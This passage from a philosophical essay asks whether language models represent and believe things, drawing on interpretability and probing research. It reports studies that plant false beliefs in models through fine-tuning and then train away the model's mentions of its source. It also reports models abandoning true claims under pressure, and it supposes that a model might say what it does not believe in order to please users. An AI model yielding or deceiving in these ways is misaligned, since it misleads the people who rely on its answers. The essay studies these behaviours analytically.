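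In 2024, however, researchers found that the model relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that sometimes conflict but whose combined output is usually right. Late in the game, the model often selects a move before it has finished computing the state of the board, since almost any empty square is legal by then. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues that tested whether such models treat the game consistently. A model trained on random games passed, but one trained on games from human championships did not. Strong players reach only a small part of the space of possible positions, so training on their games does less to teach a model how the rest of it works.

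There is still evidence that Othello-GPT has internal states that track the board and affect its moves. A jumble of rules can produce a fairly accurate internal board, just as a person can recognise a friend from a jumble of cues. But Millière and Buckner point out that there is no evidence the model uses this board to try out future moves. It has something like a diagram of the current position, which is less than a chess player uses to think ahead.

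### Evidence from larger models

A commercial language model's activations are much harder to interpret than Othello-GPT's, because the model learns from text about almost everything rather than about one small, rule-governed world. One tool for interpreting them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of patterns, using only a few at a time. In 2024, Anthropic researchers used one to find a pattern in the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the pattern at ten times its usual strength, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and claimed to be the bridge.

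This shows that the pattern affects what the model writes, but perhaps only by making certain words more likely. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced longer chains of steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, patterns for possible rhyme words became active at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second. If the researchers suppressed the planned word or replaced it, the whole second line changed to lead to a different ending. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the model combined separately stored facts to answer questions, and that many of the same patterns were active whether a concept was expressed in English, French or Chinese.

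The strongest quantitative evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that token now or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of such effects. It can be applied to the activations at any point to list words the model is ready to produce.

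In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "soccer", the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction and changed nothing else, the model said "rugby". They repeated this across 14 categories, each time choosing a replacement from outside the model's ten most likely answers. After the swap, the replacement was among the model's top five answers in 88 per cent of trials.

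They then recorded the model's full pattern of activations for each concept and split it into the part made up of lens directions and the rest. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the pattern. Swapping only this part put the replacement among the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

The high success rate is partly a result of the lens's design, since the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words. It is more surprising that such a small part of the pattern had most of the effect. Still, the experiment mainly concerns how the model reports things, and a state could help a model say "rugby" without doing much else.

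A different experiment gives better evidence that some of these states can stand in for things that are absent. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange", though nothing in the copied sentence suggested fruit. This could be an after-effect of the instruction, since merely mentioning a concept could bring it up almost as strongly. But when they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither number appeared in the request or in what the model wrote.

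This is much like multiplying 17 by 6 in the dark. The model reached an intermediate result and used it, or something that went with it, to get the answer, with no outward sign of either step. To show that such states matter to the model's reasoning, researchers also have to remove them. Gurnee and colleagues report that when they suppressed the lens directions, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but struggled with more complex reasoning.

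### Goldstein and Levinstein's five conditions

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from different theories and argue that language models meet them all.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Internal states vary with features of the world | Probes can read the Othello board |
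| Causal power | Those states affect what the system does | Changing the board changes the moves |
| Reasoning | The states interact as they would in ordinary reasoning | Claude combines separately stored facts |
| Structure | Relations among the states mirror relations among things | Colour words have an arrangement like that of perceived colours |
| Selection | Something like evolution produced the states | Training keeps changes that reduce error |

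The first two have the best support, because researchers have tested them directly, in small models and large ones.

Some evidence for structure comes from a 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, 60 examples that matched colour names with the numerical codes computers use for them. All the examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the test codes came from another. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the examples matched names and codes at random. In case the model had seen the real codes in training, the researchers also shifted all the pairs while keeping the relations between the colours. The model did just as well, at 36 per cent. It seems to have learned how colours are related, not just a list of codes.

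Other researchers have found that the positions of cities and the dates of historical events can easily be read from the activations of Llama 2, an openly available model. But Millière and Buckner note that such correspondences are easy to find and matter only if the system uses them. The claim that large models use correspondences with the real world remains more controversial than the same claim about Othello.

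Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, defend a strict version of the structural view, with Gładziejewski's four requirements. Othello-GPT's board plausibly meets the first two, since it corresponds to the game and guides moves. The arithmetic in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is some evidence for the third, use when the object is absent. The fourth, the ability to detect errors, has the least support. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens sometimes showed "damn" when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. The model may have registered a failure, but it was a failure to follow an instruction rather than a mistake about what is true.

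The reasoning condition also has mixed support. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers the way we add hours on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. The network first memorised its examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them as rotations, which also worked for new sums. This is a clear case of a general method replacing memorisation, though this kind of addition is quite different from the everyday reasoning the condition describes.

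Goldstein and Levinstein accept that even a robot vacuum cleaner might partly meet some of these conditions, but argue that language models meet them to a greater degree. They also think representation isn't enough for belief, which requires stable tendencies to act. The selection condition is more a matter of philosophy than of experiment, and it may determine whether a model's states are about the world at all.

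### Shortcuts and broken maps

A model that has learned something general in one area may still rely on shortcuts in another. In the "reversal curse", for example, a model that can name a celebrity's parent often can't name the celebrity when given the parent. It has no trouble if both names are in the prompt, so the problem lies in how training stores facts in the weights. On an account like Matthen's, beliefs have content because they interact in suitable ways. A stored fact that the model can use in only one direction fits that account less well than the temporary states the model forms while reading.

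OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden sentence was likely, but only 13 per cent when it was unlikely. Someone applying the cipher's rule would have done about equally well on both. According to van Duijn and colleagues, later models that reason step by step do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects them. They also cite a 2025 study which found that language models did arithmetic with many small rules, each for a narrow numerical pattern, rather than a general procedure.

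Some models predict well but seem to lack an accurate representation of what they predict. Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi journeys in Manhattan until they could predict the next turn almost perfectly. When the researchers introduced unusual but possible detours, the models' performance collapsed. A street map reconstructed from the predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. In a later study, models learned to predict the orbits of planets, but their predictions implied laws of force that were not Newton's and didn't carry over to new problems.

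The taxi models could be described as having a bad map, or as having no map and only a collection of habits that worked on normal routes. On Yetman's account we don't have to choose, because robustness is relative to a task and a setting, and the models' behaviour was robust only on the usual routes. This is reasonable, but it means we learn little from the claim that "the model represents the city" until we know how far from its training the representation still works. People who know Manhattan can also get lost, but they don't usually rely on streets that could not exist.

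These failures are evidence against a coherent model of the whole city, but much weaker evidence against representations of any kind. The random Othello games suggest that training data partly explains the difference. Passengers mostly want sensible routes, so taxi records contain little about what happens when a driver takes an unusual one.

### How far can we trust the tools?

In 2024 Levinstein and another colleague, Daniel Herrmann, tested probes that seemed to find a representation of truth. Using activations from the first version of Llama, the probes distinguished true statements from false ones with 72 to 97 per cent accuracy. But their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases below chance, on negated versions of the same statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had found something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

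Yetman replies that such a probe has still found information. Cells in the first visual area of the brain respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet later areas use their signals as information about objects. This defends the claim that the activations carry information about truth, but it doesn't show that they represent truth. To show that, researchers need cases where truth no longer occurs together with whatever usually accompanies it, as happens when someone adds "not" to a statement.

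Interventions can also mislead. If two parts of a network can perform the same function, disabling one may change nothing even if the network was using it. One set of activations may also carry several kinds of information, so changing it may affect more than the researchers intended. They can guard against this by checking that probes for the other features still produce the same results.

Sparse autoencoders always produce a list of patterns, and a pattern that looks meaningful to us may not be one of the units the model uses. Yetman cites evidence from 2025 that ordinary probes find representations more reliably than sparse autoencoders do. The Jacobian lens detects only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model.

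The lens can also miss information that the model is using. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked it to predict the next word, it predicted an adjective, but no word for "adjective" appeared in the lens. When they asked which part of speech was coming, such words did appear. The model had used the information both times but made it available for report only when the task required it. Failing to find information with the lens is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

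### Is the content borrowed from people?

If some activations do represent something, one might think that their content comes from people, as the content of Otto's notebook does, because a language model learns from what people wrote.

This worry goes back to the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad named in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn what Chinese words mean from a dictionary written only in Chinese, because every definition leads to more unknown symbols. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the point to language models in 2020. They imagined a very clever octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people sending messages over it. The octopus can handle small talk, but it struggles when the other person describes a newly invented catapult or asks for help against a bear, because it has never encountered anything the words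 refer to.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get round this problem without solving it, by using content that people have already connected to the world. They compare two routes from a question to an answer. For a question h, P_human(h) is the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a reader could draw from the model's output. The answer is sound if:

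P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

The model must claim only what the sources support. If it gives the museum's address correctly but adds a founding date that no source supports, the answer is unsound, even if the date happens to be right. A person also has a connection to the world through experience, which the model lacks.

This definition helps us decide when we can rely on an answer, but not whether the model has content of its own, because Floridi and colleagues deliberately leave out how the model works inside. A look-up table and a model with an internal board would count as equally sound if they gave the same answers. Floridi and colleagues base their conclusion about grounding on the missing connection through experience, so they have to show that content requires such a connection.

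In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro asks critics of AI to say in advance what evidence would change their minds, and complains that Floridi's earlier denial that these systems are intelligent follows from his definitions. Gilestro still accepts that doubts about grounding are legitimate, and that someone might grant that a model has internal representations while denying that those representations have grounded meaning. The objection that grounding requires experience is at least specific, but it weakens as models change, because many now take in images as well as text, and some control robots.

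Goldstein and Levinstein argue that even a model trained only on text is connected to the world, because cats, for example, cause people to write about cats, and that writing affects the model. A representation also doesn't have to be an effect of the thing it represents. A falling barometer carries information about a coming storm, though the storm doesn't cause it to fall. They are unsure whether the octopus represents the catapult, but they think a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about whatever produces the messages, as scientists did about microbes before they could see them.

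The words "53rd Street" on a screen have their meaning by convention, whatever produced them, but no convention assigns a meaning to a model's activations. Nobody decided that a certain direction in Othello-GPT would stand for "mine". Researchers had to discover it, after first looking for something else. Aizawa takes "derived" content to mean conventional content, and in that sense the content of the model's board representation, if it has any, is not derived. The model got its information from records of games that people or programs had made, but that doesn't make the content conventional, any more than a similar history does for mental images of cars.

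The grounding problem is better understood as a doubt about whether the activations have content at all. Structure alone won't settle this. GPT-3 could fit the same relations to the shifted colour codes as to the real ones, which suggests that the relations don't determine which colours they are about. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that something besides structure is needed to determine what a state refers to.

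### What training selects for

In theories like Millikan's, what a state represents depends on its history. A frog's visual system may respond to bees as well as flies, but responding to flies is what helped the frog's ancestors survive. That is a reason to say that the system misrepresents bees as flies, rather than correctly representing them as "fly or bee".

Training may provide a similar history for a language model. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the model's predictions, so the weights that last are the ones that help. Unlike mutations, these adjustments are not random. Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes no difference, since both processes can give a state a function. This seems right. If biologists discovered that a frog's mutations had been less random than they thought, it would be odd to conclude that the frog's states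 had no content.

The function of a model's internal states is harder to identify. Millière and Buckner note that training a model to predict text seems to select for states that track features of text, such as whether a noun is plural, rather than states that track the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world may be a means of predicting text. A heart's function is to pump blood, even though evolution favoured hearts only because pumping helped animals survive and reproduce. Likewise, Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but it could do that well by keeping track of the board.

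The reply works well for Othello, where the board determines which moves are legal. It is less convincing for ordinary text, because what people write depends on what they believe as well as on what is true. A model predicting how people complete a sentence about a popular myth will often do better by tracking the myth. When a model's activations indicate that the museum is on 53rd Street, their function may be to track where the museum is, or only where people say it is.

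Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later training can close this gap. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on human judgements of its answers, and those judgements depend partly on whether the answers are factually accurate. If they are right, a model doesn't need eyes or a body to represent the world, and having them wouldn't be enough without the right kind of training. But the people who judge the answers can reward only what they believe is accurate, so the training will select for any mistake they share.

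Some training depends less on what anyone believes and more on the results of a model's actions. For example, a program either runs or crashes, and an AI agent that deletes a file can no longer open it. If developers train the model on records of such attempts, they select for states that are right about the program or the file. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that without this training, the feedback reaches the agent only as more text to read. They know of no test of whether acting in this way changes a model's representations.

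Hutto and Myin's objection that selection explains failure but not falsity applies to frogs as well, so it isn't a special problem for machines. If selection can give states content at all, some states in a model will probably have more definite content than others. For example, a state that tracks whether a file exists has a fairly clear function if developers trained the model on the results of its own actions, but the function of a state that tracks a museum's address is less certain if the model has only read about the museum.

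## When does an AI system believe something?

A state can represent something without being a belief about it. Believing that the pills are in the second drawer means taking that to be true. A person who imagines or doubts that they are there represents them as being there but does not believe it. Likewise, Gurnee and colleagues found a representation of "orange" in Claude's activations, but that is no reason to say that the model believed anything about oranges.

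Philosophers disagree about what it takes to believe something. Representationalists hold that a believer has an internal state with the right content and uses it the way beliefs are used. Interpretationists and dispositionalists look for a pattern in what the believer does or would do, whatever is going on inside. The difference matters for machines because we can look inside them far more easily than inside people, but their behaviour is less familiar to us.

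Suppose a hospital ward has two machines. One is a chatbot that staff consult by typing. At the start of a conversation, a nurse tells it that the pills are in the second drawer. The other is a robot that put the pills in that drawer yesterday. Does either machine believe that the pills are there?

### Looking for the belief inside

There is a neat way to find out how strongly a person believes something. Ask for a probability x that the pills are in the second drawer, and promise to pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if they are there and 1 − x² dollars if they are not. If the person's real degree of confidence is p, the expected payment is:

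p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

This is largest when x = p. Someone who is 80 per cent confident can expect 84 cents by saying so, but only 80 cents by claiming to be certain.

This method fails with a language model, which cannot receive the money and might not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth. By this they mean some way in which the model marks a sentence as true or false and then uses the mark, along with other information, to work out what to write. They give four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

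1. Accuracy: on subjects where we would expect the model to be well informed, the marks are mostly right.
2. Coherence: the marks are consistent with one another, extend to combinations such as "P and Q", and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
3. Uniformity: the model marks truth in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or pills.
4. Use: the model relies on the marks as a believer relies on beliefs, so it generally does better at its tasks when they are right.

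Accuracy is not enough by itself, because researchers can test it only on settled facts. Those facts tend to share other features, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by most Westerners. Coherence is not enough either, since the claims that are true in a novel may fit together perfectly. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model that marked truth differently for every subject might still track it, but we could not read the model's beliefs on subjects where we did not already know the answers.

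The standard of use best separates believing from merely representing. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then change its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" is marked as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the mark. On the ward, they could do the same with "the pills are in the second drawer" and see whether the chatbot sends the next nurse to look elsewhere and whether the robot goes to a different drawer.

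But what a system does with a belief also depends on its aims. A robot hiding the pills from a thief would use the same belief to lead the thief away from the drawer. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that nobody understands models well enough to test whether they use a representation across all their tasks. They leave open whether models have beliefs in this sense, and think it would not be very useful to talk about a model's beliefs if no representation met the standards.

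### What truth probes have found

Herrmann and Levinstein showed that some probes for truth failed when researchers added "not" to the sentences. Part of the reason may be that the probes read activations from layers too early in the model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models. In a 32-layer version of Llama, the probes could classify sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" almost perfectly by the fourth layer. But from the fourth layer to the tenth, they labelled nearly all true negated sentences false and nearly all false ones true. In the middle layers, they classified both kinds of sentence well. Perhaps the early layers register that Paris and France go together before the model has taken account of the "not".

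The model also matters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked some well-known results by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, comparing their probes with predictions from the wording of the sentences alone. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers were 97 per cent accurate on Spanish translations, compared with 49 per cent from wording alone. The two subjects have no obvious common feature except that some of the statements are true. Yet probes trained only on statements that one number is larger than another did badly on statements that one is smaller, scoring 7 per cent with a model of 13 billion parameters and 55 per cent with one of 70 billion.

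Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model only has to recall facts. The directions fail when judging a statement requires keeping track of intermediate results, as with "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" or a statement about how many cities on a list are in Germany. They also change when someone instructs the model to judge whether a statement is correct. So there is fairly good evidence that some models internally distinguish true sentences from false ones, but much less evidence that they do it in a uniform way.

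Most of this evidence concerns facts that models learn in training, but the chatbot learned about the pills from a nurse. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schouten and colleagues, in which adding a premise before a statement could change whether a probe classed the statement as true. The nurse's remark might likewise change how a probe classes "the second drawer is empty". Even then, the probe could be detecting what follows from the conversation, which is not always what the model takes to be true.

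### Believing it or going along with it

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that research of this kind cannot identify beliefs by itself. Their main worry is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as a sufficient basis for action. For the length of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says, fits with her other claims and comes up in many different arguments. A state like hers could therefore do well on coherence, uniformity and use without being a belief.

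Friedman and Duede say that to tell belief from acceptance, we have to watch what someone does as circumstances change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while what we accept varies with what is at stake. If the head nurse told the robot to treat the second drawer as the place for the pills during a fire drill, a probe might give the same result as if the robot believed the pills were there. We would learn more by seeing where the robot went for the pills after the drill.

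Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience. Weakly electric fish locate objects by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. They realised only by watching fish hunt that whole-body signals are mainly communication from other fish, while prey affects a small patch of the body. When they applied signals to small patches, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

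The argument shows that behaviour has to guide the search, but looking inside a system can still clarify what its behaviour leaves unclear. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false statements in the instructions of a small model, Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with one, it almost always mentioned where the statement came from. They also read its activations with the Jacobian lens and found words such as "false" and "wrong" far more often than when they gave it no such statement. The model seems to have accepted the statements without believing them.

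They then trained the model on documents that treated thousands of false statements as fact. Each document followed an instruction that contained the statement. Next, they gave the model false statements it had never seen. The original model acted on such statements without citing the instructions in 9 per cent of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 statements and to 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The signs of falsehood in the lens also largely disappeared. But when challenged, the trained model gave up the statements more easily than models each trained on documents about a single statement. The researchers later rewarded the model for not mentioning its instructions, but warned that this trained it on their own measure of belief and made the measure harder to trust.

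These experiments build on *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025), which proposed three signs that a model's belief is deep. The belief affects answers to questions several steps removed from it, it survives challenge and self-scrutiny, and the model represents it much as it represents genuine knowledge. By these measures, training a model on documents often produced deep beliefs, while simply telling it something did not. Beliefs produced by training were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

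The chatbot on the ward would probably do badly on such tests, but some of them are too strict for its case. Sutradhar and Roger count a model as failing if it cites the prompt as its source. That makes sense for a claim the model has reason to reject. But we would expect the chatbot to know about the drawer only from the nurse, and a human colleague who said "Anna told me they're in the second drawer" might well believe it.

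### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

The robot comes from *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* by Schwitzgebel, who thinks that the underlying mechanisms do not matter to what belief is. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain causes her to be sociable, but being an extravert is a matter of how she tends to act, think and feel. Likewise, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to wince at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste when he buys a pair. No list of these dispositions is complete, and unusual circumstances can reverse some of them. Someone who wants to put off a suitor might wear plaid dungarees because she thinks they are hideous.

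Schwitzgebel calls this superficialism, because on this view whether someone believes something depends only on facts near the surface. He argues for it partly from cases, such as an alien with an entirely different internal structure that recoils from plaid dungarees and otherwise reacts to them as we would. Most of us would say that the alien finds them hideous. He also appeals to our reasons for using the word "belief". We ask what a friend believes because we care about what she will do, feel and conclude, and we rarely care how her brain stores the belief.

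Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of the surface, so a robot without any would be at best an in-between case. Because he doesn't expect people to agree on which machines are conscious, he introduces a second notion, belief\*, which leaves consciousness out. A language model has a belief\* if it roughly meets five conditions.

| Condition for a belief\* that P | What the ward's chatbot would do |
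|---|---|
| It consistently says P when someone asks directly | Name the second drawer whenever someone asks where the pills are |
| It often says P when P is relevant to something else it is writing | Mention the drawer in its notes for the night shift |
| It rarely denies P, denies what plainly follows from P, or professes ignorance | Not list the second drawer among the empty ones |
| It draws important conclusions from P and its other beliefs\* | On hearing that the drawer is locked, say that the nurse will need the key |
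| These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence turns up | Give the same answer later, unless someone reports moving the pills |

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought the models then available did not generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 would prefer waffles to eggs on one occasion and eggs to waffles on another. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. But he thought models did well on widely known facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. He does not want a sharp threshold, since human believers are inconsistent too. He recommends attributing beliefs\* when doing so is good enough for the purpose.

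The robot's behavior gives us more evidence. If it rolls straight to the second drawer at pill time, we will naturally say that it knows where the pills are, and if it searches the room, we will say that it doesn't. We could also move the pills while it is away, as psychologists move objects to test whether children understand false beliefs. If the robot goes to the old drawer, finds it empty and asks whether somebody has moved the pills, the best short explanation is that it believed\* they were still there. Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk soon because it is hard to say aloud.

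Belief\* is useful for predicting machines, but it is a poor mark of the cognitive. The imaginary program with a stored reply for every sensible conversation would meet all five conditions without thinking. Schwitzgebel could rightly reply that nobody could build such a program, so any real system that meets the conditions will do so in a way more interesting than looking up stored replies. But then the behaviour is evidence that the system thinks, and we still need an account of what its thinking consists of.

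### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that language models have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They start from plain observations, such as that a model answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from a theory of mind or the details of computation. They then add plausible links between mental capacities. For example, when a nurse asks a chatbot where the pills are, it answers. They argue that answering implies knowing, and knowing implies believing. Similarly, a robot that fetches the pills is acting, and acting implies an intention.

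The links are reasonable as rules about people, though even people sometimes answer by guessing. The observation is harder to agree on. A telephone menu also "answers" a caller who presses 2 for the pharmacy, and nobody infers that it knows where the pharmacy is. Cappelen and Dever argue that their descriptions are not loose talk or pretence, and the chatbot does have a better claim to answering than the menu, since it can handle follow-up questions that nobody prepared for. But the argument then depends on the range and consistency of what the model does, which is what Schwitzgebel's conditions describe.

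Models also make things up and reason incorrectly. Cappelen and Dever reply that such failures do not rule out a mind, and that people often fail in similar ways. This seems right about occasional errors. A person who sometimes misremembers which drawer the pills are in can still have beliefs about where they are, but someone who named a different drawer every time they were asked would have none.

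### An actor without an actor's mind

Another explanation for the chatbot's answers is that it is playing a part. Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that we treat a chatbot much as we treat a character in a play. We can say that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer, and predict what he will do next, without thinking that Hamlet exists. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, considers a stronger version, on which attributions of mental states to chatbots are useful but never literally true.

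The view explains some of the odder outputs of language models well. When Anthropic let Claude run a small vending business in its offices, Claude wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It makes more sense to describe Claude as playing a shopkeeper than as sincerely believing that it would wear a blazer.

But an actor playing Hamlet has beliefs and intentions of his own, which explain why the performance is coherent. Shevlin asks what explains a chatbot's coherence if it is only performing. One answer is that the model combines patterns from human writing, much as players of the Surrealist game exquisite corpse each add to a drawing they can see only part of, and often produce something recognisable that nobody intended. Shevlin thinks this explanation fits models that have only learned to predict text, which drift from one voice to another, better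 than it fits trained assistants, which keep up a fairly steady character, take in new information and work with other systems.

An explanation of all this need not mention beliefs, so the reply does not refute the role-play view outright, but the robot makes the reply more convincing. A robot playing a nurse who knows where the pills are still has to open the right drawer, so something in it must really keep track of which drawer that is, even though the nurse is fictional.

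Shevlin prefers to regard language models as minimal cognitive agents, with states that are like beliefs and desires to some degree. Some psychological concepts, such as mental imagery, are "deep", in that whether they apply depends on how a process works. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet they can do the kind of task that Tetris players do by rotating shapes in their imagination. We say that they do it without imagery rather than with a different kind of imagery. Belief is a shallower concept, so it could more easily apply to a machine that works differently from us.

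Belief also varies among people. Patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they do not fit this into the rest of what they think. Andy Egan has suggested that such delusions lie between belief and imagination. Shevlin proposes comparing states along several dimensions, such as how they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other states and how much feeling goes with them. The chatbot's state might combine freely with everything it knows about hospitals but vanish at the end of the conversation. The robot's might last for weeks but affect little besides its trips to the drawer. Comparing these dimensions describes the machines better than a yes or no, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on them would still have to say which dimensions mattered.

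### "It only predicts the next token"

Many people think that none of this can apply to a language model, because it only predicts text. Shanahan (2022) gave an influential version of this objection in *Talking About Large Language Models*, arguing that a bare model does not really know anything. Some of the word sequences it predicts are true statements, but he thought only the people who use the model or supplied its data can notice this.

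The usual reply is that the objection confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, note that one could call people "just next-child producers", because evolution selected their ancestors for reproducing. That would not show that people have no beliefs. They add that developers now usually train models in other ways too, although prediction still uses most of the data and computing power.

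Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way prediction could lead a model to distinguish truth from falsehood. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones, so a model that distinguishes the two can better predict the rest of a text. They trained a tiny one-layer model on data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions. They also found supporting evidence in full-sized models. So the difference between true and false statements can affect processing inside the model, as well as mattering to the people who use it.

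The word "just" also introduces a more general mistake. Shevlin appeals to David Marr's point that we can describe the same information-processing system by its task, the procedure it follows or the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Describing a model as a series of multiplications does not show that it has no beliefs, any more than a full account of Inga's neurons would show that she has no memory of where the museum is. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) calls this mistake the Redescription Fallacy, and connects it with a tendency to settle questions about neural networks by pure theory when evidence about their workings would help.

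These replies remove an argument against machine belief but don't provide one for it, since a thermostat also has several levels of description. And the objection is right about one kind of evidence, a chatbot's own use of words like "believe". A chatbot trained on human writing will say "I believe" and "I'm fairly sure" whether or not it believes anything, because people often write such things. If it says that it believes the pills are in the second drawer, we should pay more attention to whether it goes on to mention the key than to the word "believes".

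### Are the dispositions stable enough?

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on whether language models have beliefs and desires inconclusive. They consider instability the most serious threat to the view that models have them. A small change in the wording of a question can change what a model says or does, and it is hard to credit a system with a belief that depends on the phrasing.

They suggest two ways around this problem. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess today need not share anything with the one that wrote poetry yesterday. Or perhaps the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it does not believe. The second suggestion would explain almost any inconsistency, so it needs independent evidence. Probes could provide some if they showed that the model still marked a statement as false while agreeing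 with it.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested how firmly models hold to well-established claims, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They put eight models from October 2025, and eight successors from February 2026, through conversations with 20 rounds of pressure. The pressure included social appeals, such as to the trust between friends, and philosophical arguments, such as that a model has only statistics from its training and so cannot really know anything. Every model gave way at some point. Several of the newer ones resisted the social pressure but yielded to the philosophical arguments.

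Sokol and colleagues set a low standard for giving way. They ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a given point if it did so in any run, even if it only suspended judgement. They did not test people, and they acknowledge that the models may have been accommodating the user. A philosophy student may admit in a seminar that she cannot prove she has hands, yet still use them to pick up her bag. The corresponding test for a model would be whether it planned a flight from Sydney to Santiago any differently after agreeing that the Earth is flat. One older model did go on to describe horizons and sunsets on a flat Earth, but that might have been storytelling.

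Still, the results count somewhat against the chatbot. If it believes the pills are in the second drawer, it should change its mind when someone reports having moved them, not because a visitor says friends trust each other. The robot is better protected because it can open the drawer and look.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it when given strong evidence against it. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so what they store seems to fail this test. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn within a conversation. If a nurse tells the chatbot that she has moved the pills to the third drawer, it can use the new location for the rest of the conversation. They concede that, on Helton's argument, models might have beliefs about what is currently before them but lack standing, dispositional beliefs like Inga's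 about the museum.

AI agents provide the best evidence of stable dispositions. By late 2026 they often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do this, an agent that traces a fault to a particular file has to keep acting on that discovery over many steps, draw conclusions from it, and drop it once the fault is gone. This fits well with Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true.

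Goldstein and Levinstein raise three difficulties for such agents. The user sets the agent's goals, the agent typically starts each session with no memory of the last, and its behaviour reflects a patchwork of training and instructions rather than a unified set of aims. The first seems minor, since a nurse who fetches pills because a doctor asked for them still has beliefs about where they are. A belief also doesn't have to last long, since people can forget within an hour where they left their glasses.

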